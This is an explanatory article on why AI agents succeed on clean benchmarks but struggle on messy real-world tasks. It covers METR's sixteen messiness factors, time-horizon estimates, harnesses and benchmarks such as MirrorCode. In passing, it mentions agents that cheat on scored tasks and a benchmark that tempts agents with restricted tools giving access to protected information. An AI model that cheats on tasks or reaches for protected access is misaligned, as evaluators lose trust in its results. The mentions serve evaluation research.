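# Clean benchmarks and demonstrations versus messy real-world tasks for AI agents

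## What makes a task clean or messy

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or email. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to produce more of it. Most of what the public hears about agents comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, and from demonstrations, where companies show an agent at work. Agents often do well in both but worse on ordinary work that looks much the same. Researchers describe this difference by calling tasks "clean" or "messy". A clean task has complete instructions, the materials it needs, an environment that doesn't change during the work, and a reliable way to tell whether the result is right. A messy task lacks several of these.

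OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By October, the agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated to them, without anyone stepping in (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

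### The agent and its harness

A language model on its own only turns text into more text, but it becomes an agent when software carries out the actions it proposes and feeds the results back to it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026) describes an agent as a closed loop of five operations: perceiving its surroundings, tracking the state of the task, deciding, acting, and adapting to the results. By this definition, a chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent, and neither is a script that runs the same steps whatever happens.

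The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory and passes results back to it. Guo and colleagues divide it into six components: a channel for observations, a manager for the text the model sees at each step, the control loop, an interface for actions, a store for files and progress, and a layer that checks the work and enforces limits. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, ran most of their models in a very simple harness. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches its usage limit. OpenAI's o1 seemed to struggle with tools, so they gave it a more complex harness, in which the model proposed six commands at each step and scored each one twice before the harness ran the highest-scoring one. A benchmark score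 therefore measures the model and harness together, and a different harness may change it.

### What a benchmark task consists of

Kwa and colleagues, most of them at METR, took 97 of their 170 tasks from HCAST, a suite of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Each HCAST task has instructions, typically between a sentence or two and a few paragraphs long; a starting environment, which usually holds code, data and documentation; and code that scores the result from 0 to 1. Many tasks allow only a 0 or a 1. For the others, the researchers set a threshold above which a result counts as a success.

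The same parts appear elsewhere under other names. Each case in *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents handle incomplete instructions, combines a request, an initial workspace, a server that supplies the agent's tools, and an evaluator. The workspace and tools make up the starting environment, which may not be helpful. Besides the tools needed for the task, the server includes distractors that lead to a different goal and restricted tools that give access to protected information.

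A benchmark's automatic grader scores the finished work, and the agent may not have access to it while working. A programmer with a test suite can run it, see a failure and try again. An agent that cannot run the grader has to decide for itself when the work is done, even if the grader scores every answer correctly.

In a demonstration, the presenter chooses the task and an audience sees the result. Suppose a company films its agent planning a trip and booking the hotel. Viewers can see that the booking went through, but they don't know how many other trips the presenter tried first, and nobody wrote down beforehand what would have counted as failure. A benchmark is much stricter, because the agent attempts every task in the set and the same rule applies to each attempt. In both cases, though, somebody picked the task with some idea of what a good result would look like. At work, people often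 make the request first and decide what they wanted after seeing the result.

### A scale with two ends

Benchmark designers have had to define a clean task fairly precisely, because they reject tasks that don't qualify. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) sets out the criteria, with examples from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. A task is well-specified if two experts could read the description and each write a program to check the answer, and any solution that passed one program would also pass the other. It is verifiable if a program will almost certainly reject wrong solutions and accept right ones. Someone who knows exactly what to do must be able to finish the task within the limits on time and resources, using only what the environment contains. The task must also behave the same way next month as it does today, so it cannot rely on live outside services.

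Few office requests would pass the two-expert test, and most people making them would not want to spend the time needed to make them pass. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks behind its best-known measurements as "cleaner" than real economically valuable labour, because most jobs involve other people and measures of success that no algorithm can score. Messiness comes in degrees. A task may have an exact goal but no reliable check, or a good check but an environment that changes by the hour. To measure how messy each task was, METR's researchers listed sixteen complications and counted how many it had.

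A task is not necessarily messy just because it comes from the real world. According to Bercovich, most of the early Terminal-Bench tasks were things a contributor had once had to do at work, converted into the benchmark's format. *DuMateBench* (2026) starts from real users' sessions, but human reviewers then keep only the tasks that are well-specified, solvable and can be evaluated independently. This process preserves the subject matter but removes most of the confusion that surrounded the original request.

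Not every task with a grader is clean. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports screening three pools of ready-made environments for command-line agents. The rubric covers, among other things, whether the instructions mention files that do not exist, whether the environment gives the answer away, and whether the verifier accepts only one of two outputs that follow from equally reasonable readings of the task. Under this rubric, 35.8% of environments in the best pool were clean, compared with 3.3% in the worst. Weak verification was the most common defect in all three pools. These percentages are probably rough, since the models that applied the rubric agreed less about which environments were clean than about which were defective. Such defects also differ somewhat from the mess of a workplace. An employee who finds a file missing can ask a colleague for it, but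 an agent in a sealed test environment has nobody to ask and cannot do the task.

### Difficulty, length and unreliability

Calling a task "messy" can help explain why agents fail at it only if the word means something other than "hard for agents." Otherwise, every failure would count as evidence that the task was messy.

Proving a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to settle for decades is about as hard as intellectual work gets. But if an agent has to write the proof in a formal language that a proof checker can read, the task is also very clean, because the statement is exact, it won't change while the agent is working, and the checker determines whether the proof is valid. The same rubric for command-line environments includes the line "A hard-but-fair task is still CLEAN." Without the checker, the mathematics would be just as hard, but the task would lose one of its clean properties.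 OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, The Rundown AI reported. If the proof had been formal, a checker would have rejected the faulty step.

A short task can be messy even if no step is intellectually demanding. Suppose a manager writes to an assistant ten minutes before a call, "Can you send them the updated numbers?" The assistant has to work out who "they" are, which of two spreadsheets is the updated one, and whether the client should see the column with the profit margins. No program will check whether the choice was right, and nobody can unsend the email.

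Sometimes it is hard to tell whether a task is difficult because its instructions leave something out or because the work itself is hard. Benchmark reviewers face this problem when one of them calls a task underspecified and the task's author replies that any specialist would know what to do. Bercovich suggests adding the disputed information to the instructions and checking whether the task is still hard. If it goes from very hard to very easy, the agent was missing a fact that fits in one sentence, and if it stays hard, the difficulty is in the work itself.

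Length needs separating from messiness too. METR measures the length of a task by the time it takes a skilled person, and sums up an agent's ability in a time horizon, the length of task at which the agent should succeed half the time. Kwa and colleagues estimate it by fitting a curve to the agent's successes and failures:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $h$ is the agent's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half. With $\beta$ at 1 and natural logarithms, a task four times as long as the horizon has a one in five chance of success. The formula does not include messiness, and an eight-hour task can be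 thoroughly clean. For example, one such task in METR's collection is to make a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster without changing what it does.

Kwa and colleagues found that the messier tasks in HCAST tended to be longer and that very few short ones were messy, so comparisons of clean and messy tasks have to account for length. Length is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for an AI system. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in length.

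How long a task takes also depends on how well the person doing it knows the code. Kwa and colleagues gave agents several real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. One required adding simple comments to ten files. The maintainers, who already knew the code, needed less than five minutes, while an outside contractor needed 93. The agents failed the task in all 30 runs, though they used models from 2024, and current ones are far stronger.

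Unreliability is also distinct from messiness, and it shows only when the same agent tries the same task repeatedly. METR reports that GPT-5, a 2025 model with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR designed all these tasks to be self-contained and well-specified, so messiness is unlikely to explain much of the inconsistency. A messy task might also produce consistent failure. For example, an agent with two spreadsheets to choose from might pick the wrong one on every run.

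### One job in two forms

One of METR's tasks closely resembles ordinary office work. The agent has to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from example files. Kwa and colleagues rate the task at 56 minutes for a person. Inferring the rules takes some thought, but the agent has everything it needs to do so, the files do not change while it works, and code in the environment scores the outcome.

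In the other form, which is invented, a company is replacing its customer database, and a manager asks an agent to "get the customer records into the new format". The shared folder contains two exports of the records, made a week apart. One lists closed accounts as customers and the other leaves them out. The manager has not said who will use the output. The closed accounts must stay in if it is for the billing department, because some of them still owe money, but they should probably be removed if it is for the marketing department. The request also does not mention a nightly job that reads the customer file in the old format and prepares the next day's invoices, and the person who set up that job left the company two years ago.

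Both forms require about the same programming, and an agent that can do the first can very likely write a working script for the second. But that script might run without an error, produce a tidy file from the wrong export, and overwrite the file the nightly job was going to read. Nobody would notice until the invoices failed to appear. A longtime employee might easily avoid these mistakes by knowing which export people trust and what happens at night. Kwa and colleagues use the word "context" for information like this, which experienced employees use for a task but which is missing from the task description and unknown to most outside experts.

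Turning the office job into a benchmark task would take little work. Somebody would have to choose the export, name the department, find out about the nightly job, and write a test that runs it on the result.

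## How METR scored tasks for messiness

Each of those steps would remove one complication from the office job. To find out how much such complications lower agents' performance, Kwa and colleagues compared each task's count of the sixteen complications with the agents' results, after adjusting for the task's length.

The idea came from reading records of the agents' runs. Agents often struggled when they had no easy way to tell whether they were on the right track. For example, two of the hardest HCAST tasks for their length involve guessing a hidden mathematical function while testing it sparingly. Agents were also slow to look things up. In one task, the instructions mentioned a local file that documented an interface, but the agents typically guessed at the interface's commands and opened the file only after an error. Kwa and colleagues suspected a general pattern and also wanted to know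 whether agents were improving as quickly on messy tasks as on tidy ones.

### The tasks and the people who timed them

Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST tasks and the seven RE-Bench tasks, which are open-ended problems in machine-learning research. One RE-Bench task is to build a language model without using division or exponentiation. Another is to predict the best settings for a large training run from the results of much smaller ones. They did not score their 66 shortest tasks, which are single steps that take a person seconds, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password.

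To time the HCAST tasks, METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do them in the same environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and gave them bonuses for finishing and for being faster than the others. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes 20 minutes and another takes 80, the geometric mean is 40 minutes, while the ordinary average is 50. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks themselves because they had no successful times to use. In RE-Bench, people had eight hours to get the best score they could, so every task counts as eight hours long. An agent succeeds if it matches the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours.

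These lengths are rough. In 50 recordings that the researchers watched, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time on 5-to-15-minute tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On the longer tasks, often more than half the attempts failed, and leaving out the failures probably makes those tasks look shorter than they are. But in a later post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) pointed out that when measurements are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be overestimates. It estimated that 80% of individual timings were within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates were within a factor of four.

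### The sixteen factors

Kwa and colleagues chose 16 factors that they expected to make real work systematically harder than their own tasks and to affect how well agents perform. Two of METR's contractors and one researcher labelled the tasks, marking each factor as present or absent. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present, from 0 to 16. The paper doesn't group the factors, but they fall into five kinds.

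| Kind | Factor | When it counts as present |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and novelty | Real-life source | The task represents a whole piece of real work or comes from a real problem, and nobody has deliberately cut it down to an easier part |
| | Novel situation | An unusual constraint or property causes much of the difficulty |
| | Information seeking | The agent has to find out something it could not be expected to know, such as how an unfamiliar system behaves |
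| Goal and checking | Unstated scoring criteria | The agent does not know exactly how its result will count, and this makes the best course of action uncertain |
| | Implied purpose | A result could meet the stated conditions and still be useless for the evident purpose, and the scoring takes this into account |
| | Scoring not fully automatic | Scoring needs human judgement, or the task has rules that the scoring program does not check |
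| | No check during the work | The agent has no ready-made way to check its answer before submitting it |
| Surroundings and mistakes | Changing environment | Things that matter for success change even if the agent does nothing |
| | Unclear causes | The agent cannot easily tell whether an effect came from its own actions or from something else |
| | Limited resource | Success depends on careful use of something that runs out, such as a fixed number of guesses |
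| | Hard to reset | The agent cannot easily get back to the starting state, even if it has done nothing obviously foolish |
| | Irreversible mistakes | A fairly weak professional would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the achievable score during the first half of the work |
| Other agents | Exploited weaknesses | An opponent takes advantage of anything the agent does badly |
| | Real-time coordination | The agent has to coordinate with others, or manage several processes at once, as events unfold |
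| The agent itself | Self-modification | The agent has to change part of itself or of the code it acts through, build itself a new tool, or create data for doing so |
| | Self-improvement | The agent has to make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks |

Some of the definitions are narrower than their names suggest. A task that asks how many days there were in March 2022 doesn't count as having unstated scoring criteria, even if the instructions never mention scoring, because it's obvious what to do. Managing several training runs in parallel counts as real-time coordination, but watching over a single run doesn't.

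Kwa and colleagues illustrate other definitions with examples. For the implied purpose, they imagine an agent that has to train a good small language model. The agent might reach the required accuracy with a model that takes a minute to produce each token (a word or a piece of one), which would be of little use. For unclear causes, they imagine an agent trying to speed up a network of computers that sometimes slows down for reasons the instructions don't mention. If the network slows down after the agent makes a change, the cause could be the change, heavier use, or chance.

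All sixteen factors have the same weight, although they overlap. For example, a task might allow ten guesses at a password and deduct marks for each wrong one. That single feature could add three points to the messiness score, because the guesses are a limited resource, the agent cannot get them back, and a careless guess permanently lowers the achievable score. Similarly, any task with self-improvement very likely has self-modification too.

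The invented job of converting a company's customer records to a new format would score quite high, with six points. It is real work that nobody has simplified, and the manager has not said what the output is for. A file could match the request exactly and still be useless to the billing department. No program scores the result, the agent has nothing to check it against, and somebody has to find out about the nightly job. A strict labeller might add a seventh point because a newcomer could easily overwrite the file that the nightly job needs.

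### From length to expected success

To separate messiness from length, Kwa and colleagues first estimate how often an agent should succeed at a task given only its length, $t$. They use the time-horizon formula, $p = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\times\beta\big)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, $h$ is the agent's time horizon, and $\beta$ is the slope. They fit $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each agent, choosing the values that make its actual successes and failures most probable. Similar tasks count for less in this fit. HCAST contains families of tasks, such as making crosswords of different sizes, and each task in a family of $n$ has a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a family of four crossword tasks counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

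METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a follow-up that applied the method to other kinds of work, reports an average slope of roughly 0.6. This slope is for base-2 logarithms, so doubling a task's length lowers $\log h - \log t$ by one and multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

Take an agent with a horizon of 60 minutes. That lies between two OpenAI models in the paper, o1 at 39 minutes and o3 at about 110. For a 30-minute task,

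$$p = \sigma\big((\log_2 60 - \log_2 30)\times 0.6\big) = \sigma(0.6) \approx 0.65$$

so the agent should succeed about 65% of the time. By the same calculation, it should succeed on about 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour ones.

The prediction depends on the estimate of the agent's horizon. In a post on the limits of its method, METR (2026) put the usual error in that estimate at a factor of about two in each direction, and more for recent models. The agent's chance of completing the 30-minute task would be 50% if its true horizon were 30 minutes, and 77% if it were two hours. The prediction also assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length, which Fithian found to be only approximately true.

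The excess success rate is the agent's actual success rate on a task minus this prediction. In the 2025 paper, each agent tried each task about eight times. If the agent in the example succeeded on three of its eight attempts at the 30-minute task, its actual rate would be 38% and its excess about minus 27 percentage points.

Task length predicts agents' overall success far better than messiness does. It accounted for about 80% of the variation between tasks in success rates averaged across models. But different agents tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues measured this with a variant of the excess success rate, dividing the difference between observed and predicted success by predicted success, and found an average correlation of 0.38 between pairs of models. Something besides length therefore made certain tasks harder for agents in general, and messiness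 was a plausible candidate.

### The cost of each added factor

The tasks were fairly clean. The average messiness score across HCAST and RE-Bench was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. For comparison, Kwa and colleagues estimate that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details.

METR then fitted a straight line to predict the HCAST tasks' excess success rates from their messiness scores alone. The slope was −0.081, so each additional messiness factor was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower, after allowing for task length. The $R^2$ was 0.251 (a correlation of about −0.5), so the messiness score accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length didn't explain.

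This effect is sizeable. Suppose the 30-minute task from the example has four more messiness factors than an average task. At 8.1 percentage points each, they would lower the agent's chance of success by about 32 points, from 65% to roughly a third. Based on length alone, the agent's chance of success would be that low only on tasks of about two hours and twenty minutes. On the customer-records job, which scores six or seven for messiness, it would be 23 to 31 percentage points lower than on an average task of the same length.

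However, Kwa and colleagues compared different tasks rather than adding complications to clean tasks one at a time, and those tasks may also have differed in ways that are not on the list. The 8.1 points are therefore an average difference between tasks, and removing one particular complication might help far more or far less than that.

### Progress on clean and messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues also split the tasks into a cleaner half and a messier half to compare how fast successive models improved on each. On tasks that take a person less than an hour, the success rate in both halves rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. Agents were still better at the cleaner tasks, but the researchers found no sign that progress on the messier ones had stalled or was much slower.

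For forecasting, the rate of improvement on messy tasks matters more than the size of the gap. Kwa and colleagues estimate when an agent will have a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Starting from o1's 39 minutes and doubling every 218 days, that would take about 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon would delay the date by one doubling, or about 0.6 years, while making each doubling take twice as long would delay it by another 4.8 years. Progress has since been much faster, but the comparison still holds. A fixed handicap on messy tasks would delay agents a little, whereas slower improvement would leave them further behind every year. The results look more like a fixed handicap than slower improvement.

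The evidence for similar progress is weaker than the evidence for the performance gap. Few short tasks in the collection are very messy, so most of the messier half of the tasks under an hour are only moderately messy. METR's announcement of the results, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), also describes the trends on subsets of the tasks as noisier than the main one. Models can also improve at a similar rate on messier tasks while still performing worse on them. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that, across tasks of all lengths, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half.

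Equal gains in percentage points may also reflect different gains in ability. By the formula, with a slope of 0.6, an agent that goes from 40% to 80% on some set of tasks has doubled its time horizon three times. Going from 5% to 45% is also a gain of 40 points, but it takes about four and a half doublings. If agents started much lower on the messier tasks, their time horizons may have been doubling faster on them.

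### Projects messier than any task in the collection

The drop of 8.1 percentage points per messiness factor can't reliably be used to predict how agents would do on large real projects, because it can give impossible success rates. Suppose an agent has a 65% chance of success on a task of average messiness, with a score of 3.2, and that this matches what the task's length predicts. A research paper with a score of 9 has 5.8 more factors, which would lower the chance by 47 percentage points, to 18%. A score of 15 would lower it by 96 points, to minus 31%.

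A chance of success cannot be negative, so the straight line cannot hold at every messiness score. Kwa and colleagues call it a linear approximation that gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Suppose messiness instead lowers success along the same kind of S-shaped curve as length does, starting from 50% on a task of average messiness and falling at first by 8.1 percentage points per messiness factor. At a messiness score of 5, the curve gives 36% and the line 35%. At 9, the curve gives 13% and the line 3%. At 15, the curve gives 2% and the line minus 46%. No task scored above 8, so the data are not enough to tell which shape is right for a task like writing a research paper.

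Large projects are also messy in ways that METR's tasks mostly are not. No task in the collection involves working with or against other autonomous agents, few depend on a scarce resource, and very few penalize a single mistake. Most of the environments stay the same unless the agent changes them. The 8.1 points therefore come mainly from the factors that vary within the collection. A months-long project with several colleagues, a fixed budget and a shifting deadline would add factors that these tasks hardly tested, and nobody knows how many points an agent would lose to each of them.

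The figure of 8.1 points per factor describes the agents of 2023 to 2025, which are now old. Kwa and colleagues warn that they picked factors they thought would trouble the models of the time, which may exaggerate the effect and make the score a worse guide to models released much earlier or later. Some of those troubles have since faded. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 never solved one level of the hidden-function task, but its successor, Opus 4.6, solved it in 83% of attempts, according to METR. In March 2026, METR put Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

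The method is less dated. METR still used the same formula in 2026, with about 230 tasks, and anyone with human timings and a set of labelled tasks can repeat the messiness analysis for a newer agent. But the old tasks would no longer be enough. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and a new analysis would also need tasks with messiness scores well above 8.

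## How much the messiness score explains

Task length accounted for about four fifths of the variation in success rates on METR's tasks, and the messiness score accounted for about a quarter of the remaining fifth. That makes the score's share very roughly a twentieth of all the variation, though the two figures come from somewhat different sets of tasks. This correlation doesn't show whether messiness causes failures or merely turns up in tasks that agents would have failed anyway, which matters to someone deciding whether to tidy up a task before giving it to an agent.

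### Where the factors came from

Kwa and colleagues picked complications that seemed to trouble the models of the time, then measured their effect on the same tasks. The supporting evidence therefore includes the hidden-function tasks that partly inspired the idea. A stricter test would label new tasks before any agent had attempted them.

Adding up the factors also hides which ones matter. Suppose that having no way to check an answer lowers the success rate by 30 percentage points and that most other complications have no effect. If tasks without a check tend to have other complications too, the total score would still predict failure, but adding a check would raise the success rate and removing most of the other complications would not.

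The adjustment for length matters because messier tasks tend to be longer, but it is only as accurate as the timings behind it, which METR found to be rough. With the average slope of 0.6, a threefold error in a task's length changes a predicted success rate of 50% to 72% or 28%. That 22-point shift is nearly as large as the effect of three messiness factors. Errors unrelated to messiness only add noise to the relationship, but if people's timings are systematically too short or too long on messy tasks, the estimate of 8.1 points per factor is wrong too.

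### A messier task with a higher success rate

Kwa and colleagues also tried making a single task messier. In the original version, the agent searches nested folders of research papers for a specific fact, such as how many tasks the best-performing agent completed according to "the AR report". For the messier version, they replaced the folder names with random numbers and gave the files meaningless names like "final" and "my_file". Instead of naming the report, they told the agent only that the answer was in one of the files.

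People took 53 minutes on this version, compared with 24 on the original, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions called the file the "AR report", but its actual name was "ARA report". Given the wrong name, o1 often searched for those exact words, found nothing and guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked through the files more broadly and found the report more often. A person who sees a file called "ARA report" will probably open it, so the slightly wrong name did people little harm, and the original's tidy folders helped them a lot.

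The change is even larger by METR's own measure, the excess success rate. o1 has a time horizon of 39 minutes, so task length alone predicts about 60% success on a 24-minute task and 43% on a 53-minute one. Its excess success rate therefore rose from about minus 26 points to plus 7.

The experiment covered one task and one model, with about a hundred runs. If half the runs went to each version, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The researchers also changed the file names and the instructions together, though judging from the records of the runs, the instructions seem to have made the difference. The experiment does show how poorly intuition predicts the effect of a complication, since most people would have expected the second version to be harder for everybody.

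### Newer models and 25 other factors

In 2026 another researcher looked for properties that make METR's tasks unusually easy or hard for newer models. For each HCAST and RE-Bench task, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 explored the environment with the same tools an agent would have, then rated the task on about 25 factors, most of them yes-or-no questions. These included whether the agent can easily check its exact score any number of times, whether it can recover from any mistake, whether known approaches will be enough, and whether the task resembles those that AI companies probably train on. Several of these factors are close to the opposites of METR's messiness factors.

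The researcher compared the answers with the gap between agents' actual success rates and those predicted from task length, averaged over Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The comparison used three measures: a simple correlation, the difference between tasks with and without the factor, and how well the factor predicted whether agents would do better or worse than expected. To avoid choosing factors after seeing the results, the researcher developed the method on a small subset of tasks and wrote down the three most promising factors before analysing the full set.

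All three had small effects, and one effect was in the opposite direction from what was expected. Among the other factors, only one had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. Agents did better than expected on tasks they could solve by combining approaches they already knew, but this result was barely significant and appeared in only one of the three comparisons. Few factors would have been significant even without correcting for the number tested.

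The researcher still believes that agents are much better at some kinds of task than others, and suspects problems with the data and the method. METR's collection covers a narrow range, since nearly all the tasks are software problems that a program can score. Some factor definitions were vague, and GPT-5.4 had no worked solutions to help it judge how much new thinking a task needed. A yes-or-no rating is also too crude for that kind of judgment. An agent that cheats gets a zero even on a task it could have solved honestly, and a few tasks depend on websites that may have changed since people were timed on them. Another possible explanation is that many factors overlap and affect one another.

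Success rates near 100% add to the problem. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* (2026), a critique of METR's collection, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 94% of tasks lasting between 16 minutes and about an hour. When an agent solves nearly everything, no factor can explain much, and most of the useful variation comes from the longest tasks, which are few and have the least certain lengths. The confidence intervals were also wide, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. The older analysis added sixteen factors together, and a sum can reveal a pattern too faint to see in any one of them. The null result therefore does not refute the 8.1 points, but it makes it hard to argue that any single item on such a list reliably predicts failure within METR's collection.

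### Work that agents can check cheaply

Outside that collection, differences between kinds of task look very large. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt argues that agents do best on software engineering ("SWE") that is easy and cheap to verify and needs few new ideas. He estimated that their time horizon on such work in March 2026 was between a month and several years, about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be four times as long. On work picked at random inside AI companies, he put the horizon at a half or a third of METR's figure. Together, his estimates imply that the horizon is 40 to 60 times as long on the easily verified work as on the randomly picked work.

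Greenblatt attributes this to the agent's ability to check its own work. When checking is easy, the agent can write a set of tests, run them, fix what fails and repeat, for days if necessary. It still makes poor decisions, but the tests expose many of them before they do lasting damage. Easy checks also help when a company trains the model, because it can reward correct results automatically. To separate the two benefits, Greenblatt considers tasks that the company can score in training but the agent cannot easily check as it works. His impression is that agents do much worse on these than on work they can check themselves, and only somewhat worse still on work that nobody can easily check. If he is right, automatic scoring in training helps only a little when the agent cannot check its work during the task.

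Agents can struggle to find new ideas even when results are easy to verify. In Greenblatt's trials for Redwood Research, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work on large software projects, though the code was poor. On an AI research task that was also easy to verify, but where earlier work had already found most of the improvements, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They could measure every attempt, but they were bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. These are one person's trials on tasks he does not identify, so the contrast between the results is more informative than the exact figures.

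*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI built with METR, offers more public evidence. The agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. It can run the original program without limit, and it has the documentation and some example tests. The original therefore specifies exactly what the new program must do. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251, and the result passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes the job would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks.

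If only task length mattered, this success would be surprising. If Opus 4.7 had the 12-hour horizon that METR measured for its predecessor, the formula would give it a 16% chance of success on a two-week job and 3% on a 17-week one. METR has suggested two reasons why agents do better here than on its usual tasks: MirrorCode provides a precise specification that agents can check their work against, and AI companies may already be training on similar tasks. Memorization could be a third reason, since the original programs are open source and the models have probably seen their code. But agents rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed to rebuild some that they apparently had memorized.

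MirrorCode differs from the existing tasks in more than messiness. Replying to the critique of its collection, a METR researcher described the new tasks as less representative of the existing ones, and said that agents had partly mastered them before the benchmark was finished. Still, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from several kinds of evidence. It found that agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but did much worse when they needed strategic judgement or had to anticipate an opponent.

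The null result and Greenblatt's account can both be right. The researcher tested a version of Greenblatt's category directly and found no clear effect, but only among tasks that were already fairly checkable, so an effect could still appear across a wider range of tasks. The category may also be too coarse. *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. There is no reason to expect agents to fail in the same way at a drug trial, which is hard to verify because the check is expensive, and at a novel, which is hard to verify because readers disagree.

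### What length stands for

METR's analysis treats length and messiness as separate explanations for the same failures, but the file-name experiment shows that a complication can itself make a task longer. In METR's collection, the scrambled version would count as a 53-minute task, so its length would already account for part of the effect of the mess. The 8.1 points measure only the trouble that agents have beyond what the extra human time predicts, so the full effect of messiness could be larger.

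Long tasks may also be messy in ways that nobody has labelled. A one-minute programming task might be a single function with an obvious right answer. An eight-hour task usually involves design choices, and a month-long one may involve talking to users and writing code that others can maintain. If so, agents fail at long tasks partly because longer tasks require more judgement.

Other explanations do not involve messiness. Developers can make short training tasks more cheaply than long ones, so models have probably had more training on short ones. Long tasks may require specialist knowledge that a model lacks, though this seems unlikely for most of METR's tasks. Agents are also bad at managing time and often persist with a failing approach. Longer tasks also have more steps at which an agent can fail. An agent that fails irrecoverably on 1% of its steps would finish a hundred-step task only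 37% of the time. Real agents do not fit this simple model, because their failure rate falls as a task goes on. Early mistakes may also make later ones more likely because they stay in the text the model reads, but the falling failure rate is evidence against the simplest form of this explanation too.

Comparing similar tasks removes some of these differences. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), a test environment for assistants that work with images as well as text, tried eight models on 120 tasks from six families. Within families, tasks whose reference solutions needed more actions had lower success rates. The researchers caution that longer tasks may also be harder in other ways, so this does not prove that length causes the failures.

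*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) shows how such comparisons can mislead when tasks differ in difficulty. It examined the length of the agent's own run, rather than the time a person needs, for 19 coding agents. Each agent's failed runs tended to be longer than its successful ones, but harder tasks produce longer runs whether or not the agent succeeds. When different agents were compared on the same task, the successful runs tended to be longer.

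The time a task takes people is not a universal measure of its difficulty for agents either. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of work on a computer screen, 76% of the tasks that were hard for people were also hard for agents, but so were 44% of the tasks that were easy for people. For example, closing a moving pop-up window is a short task with a clear goal, and a person does it without thinking, but an agent that sees only occasional screenshots may miss the window repeatedly.

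Length may even be the wrong thing to measure for the huge projects Greenblatt describes. A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* proposed asking instead how long each worker would need to stay if an unlimited supply of people took turns on the project. With a reference program and good tests, a newcomer can pick one failing test, fix it and leave, so a project of many months might need workers who stay only a few days or a week. Greenblatt broadly agreed, though he wanted to limit the total labour. On this view, good checks let agents split one long task into many short ones, and a messy project is hard partly because nobody can divide it so neatly.

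### Real sources and added complications

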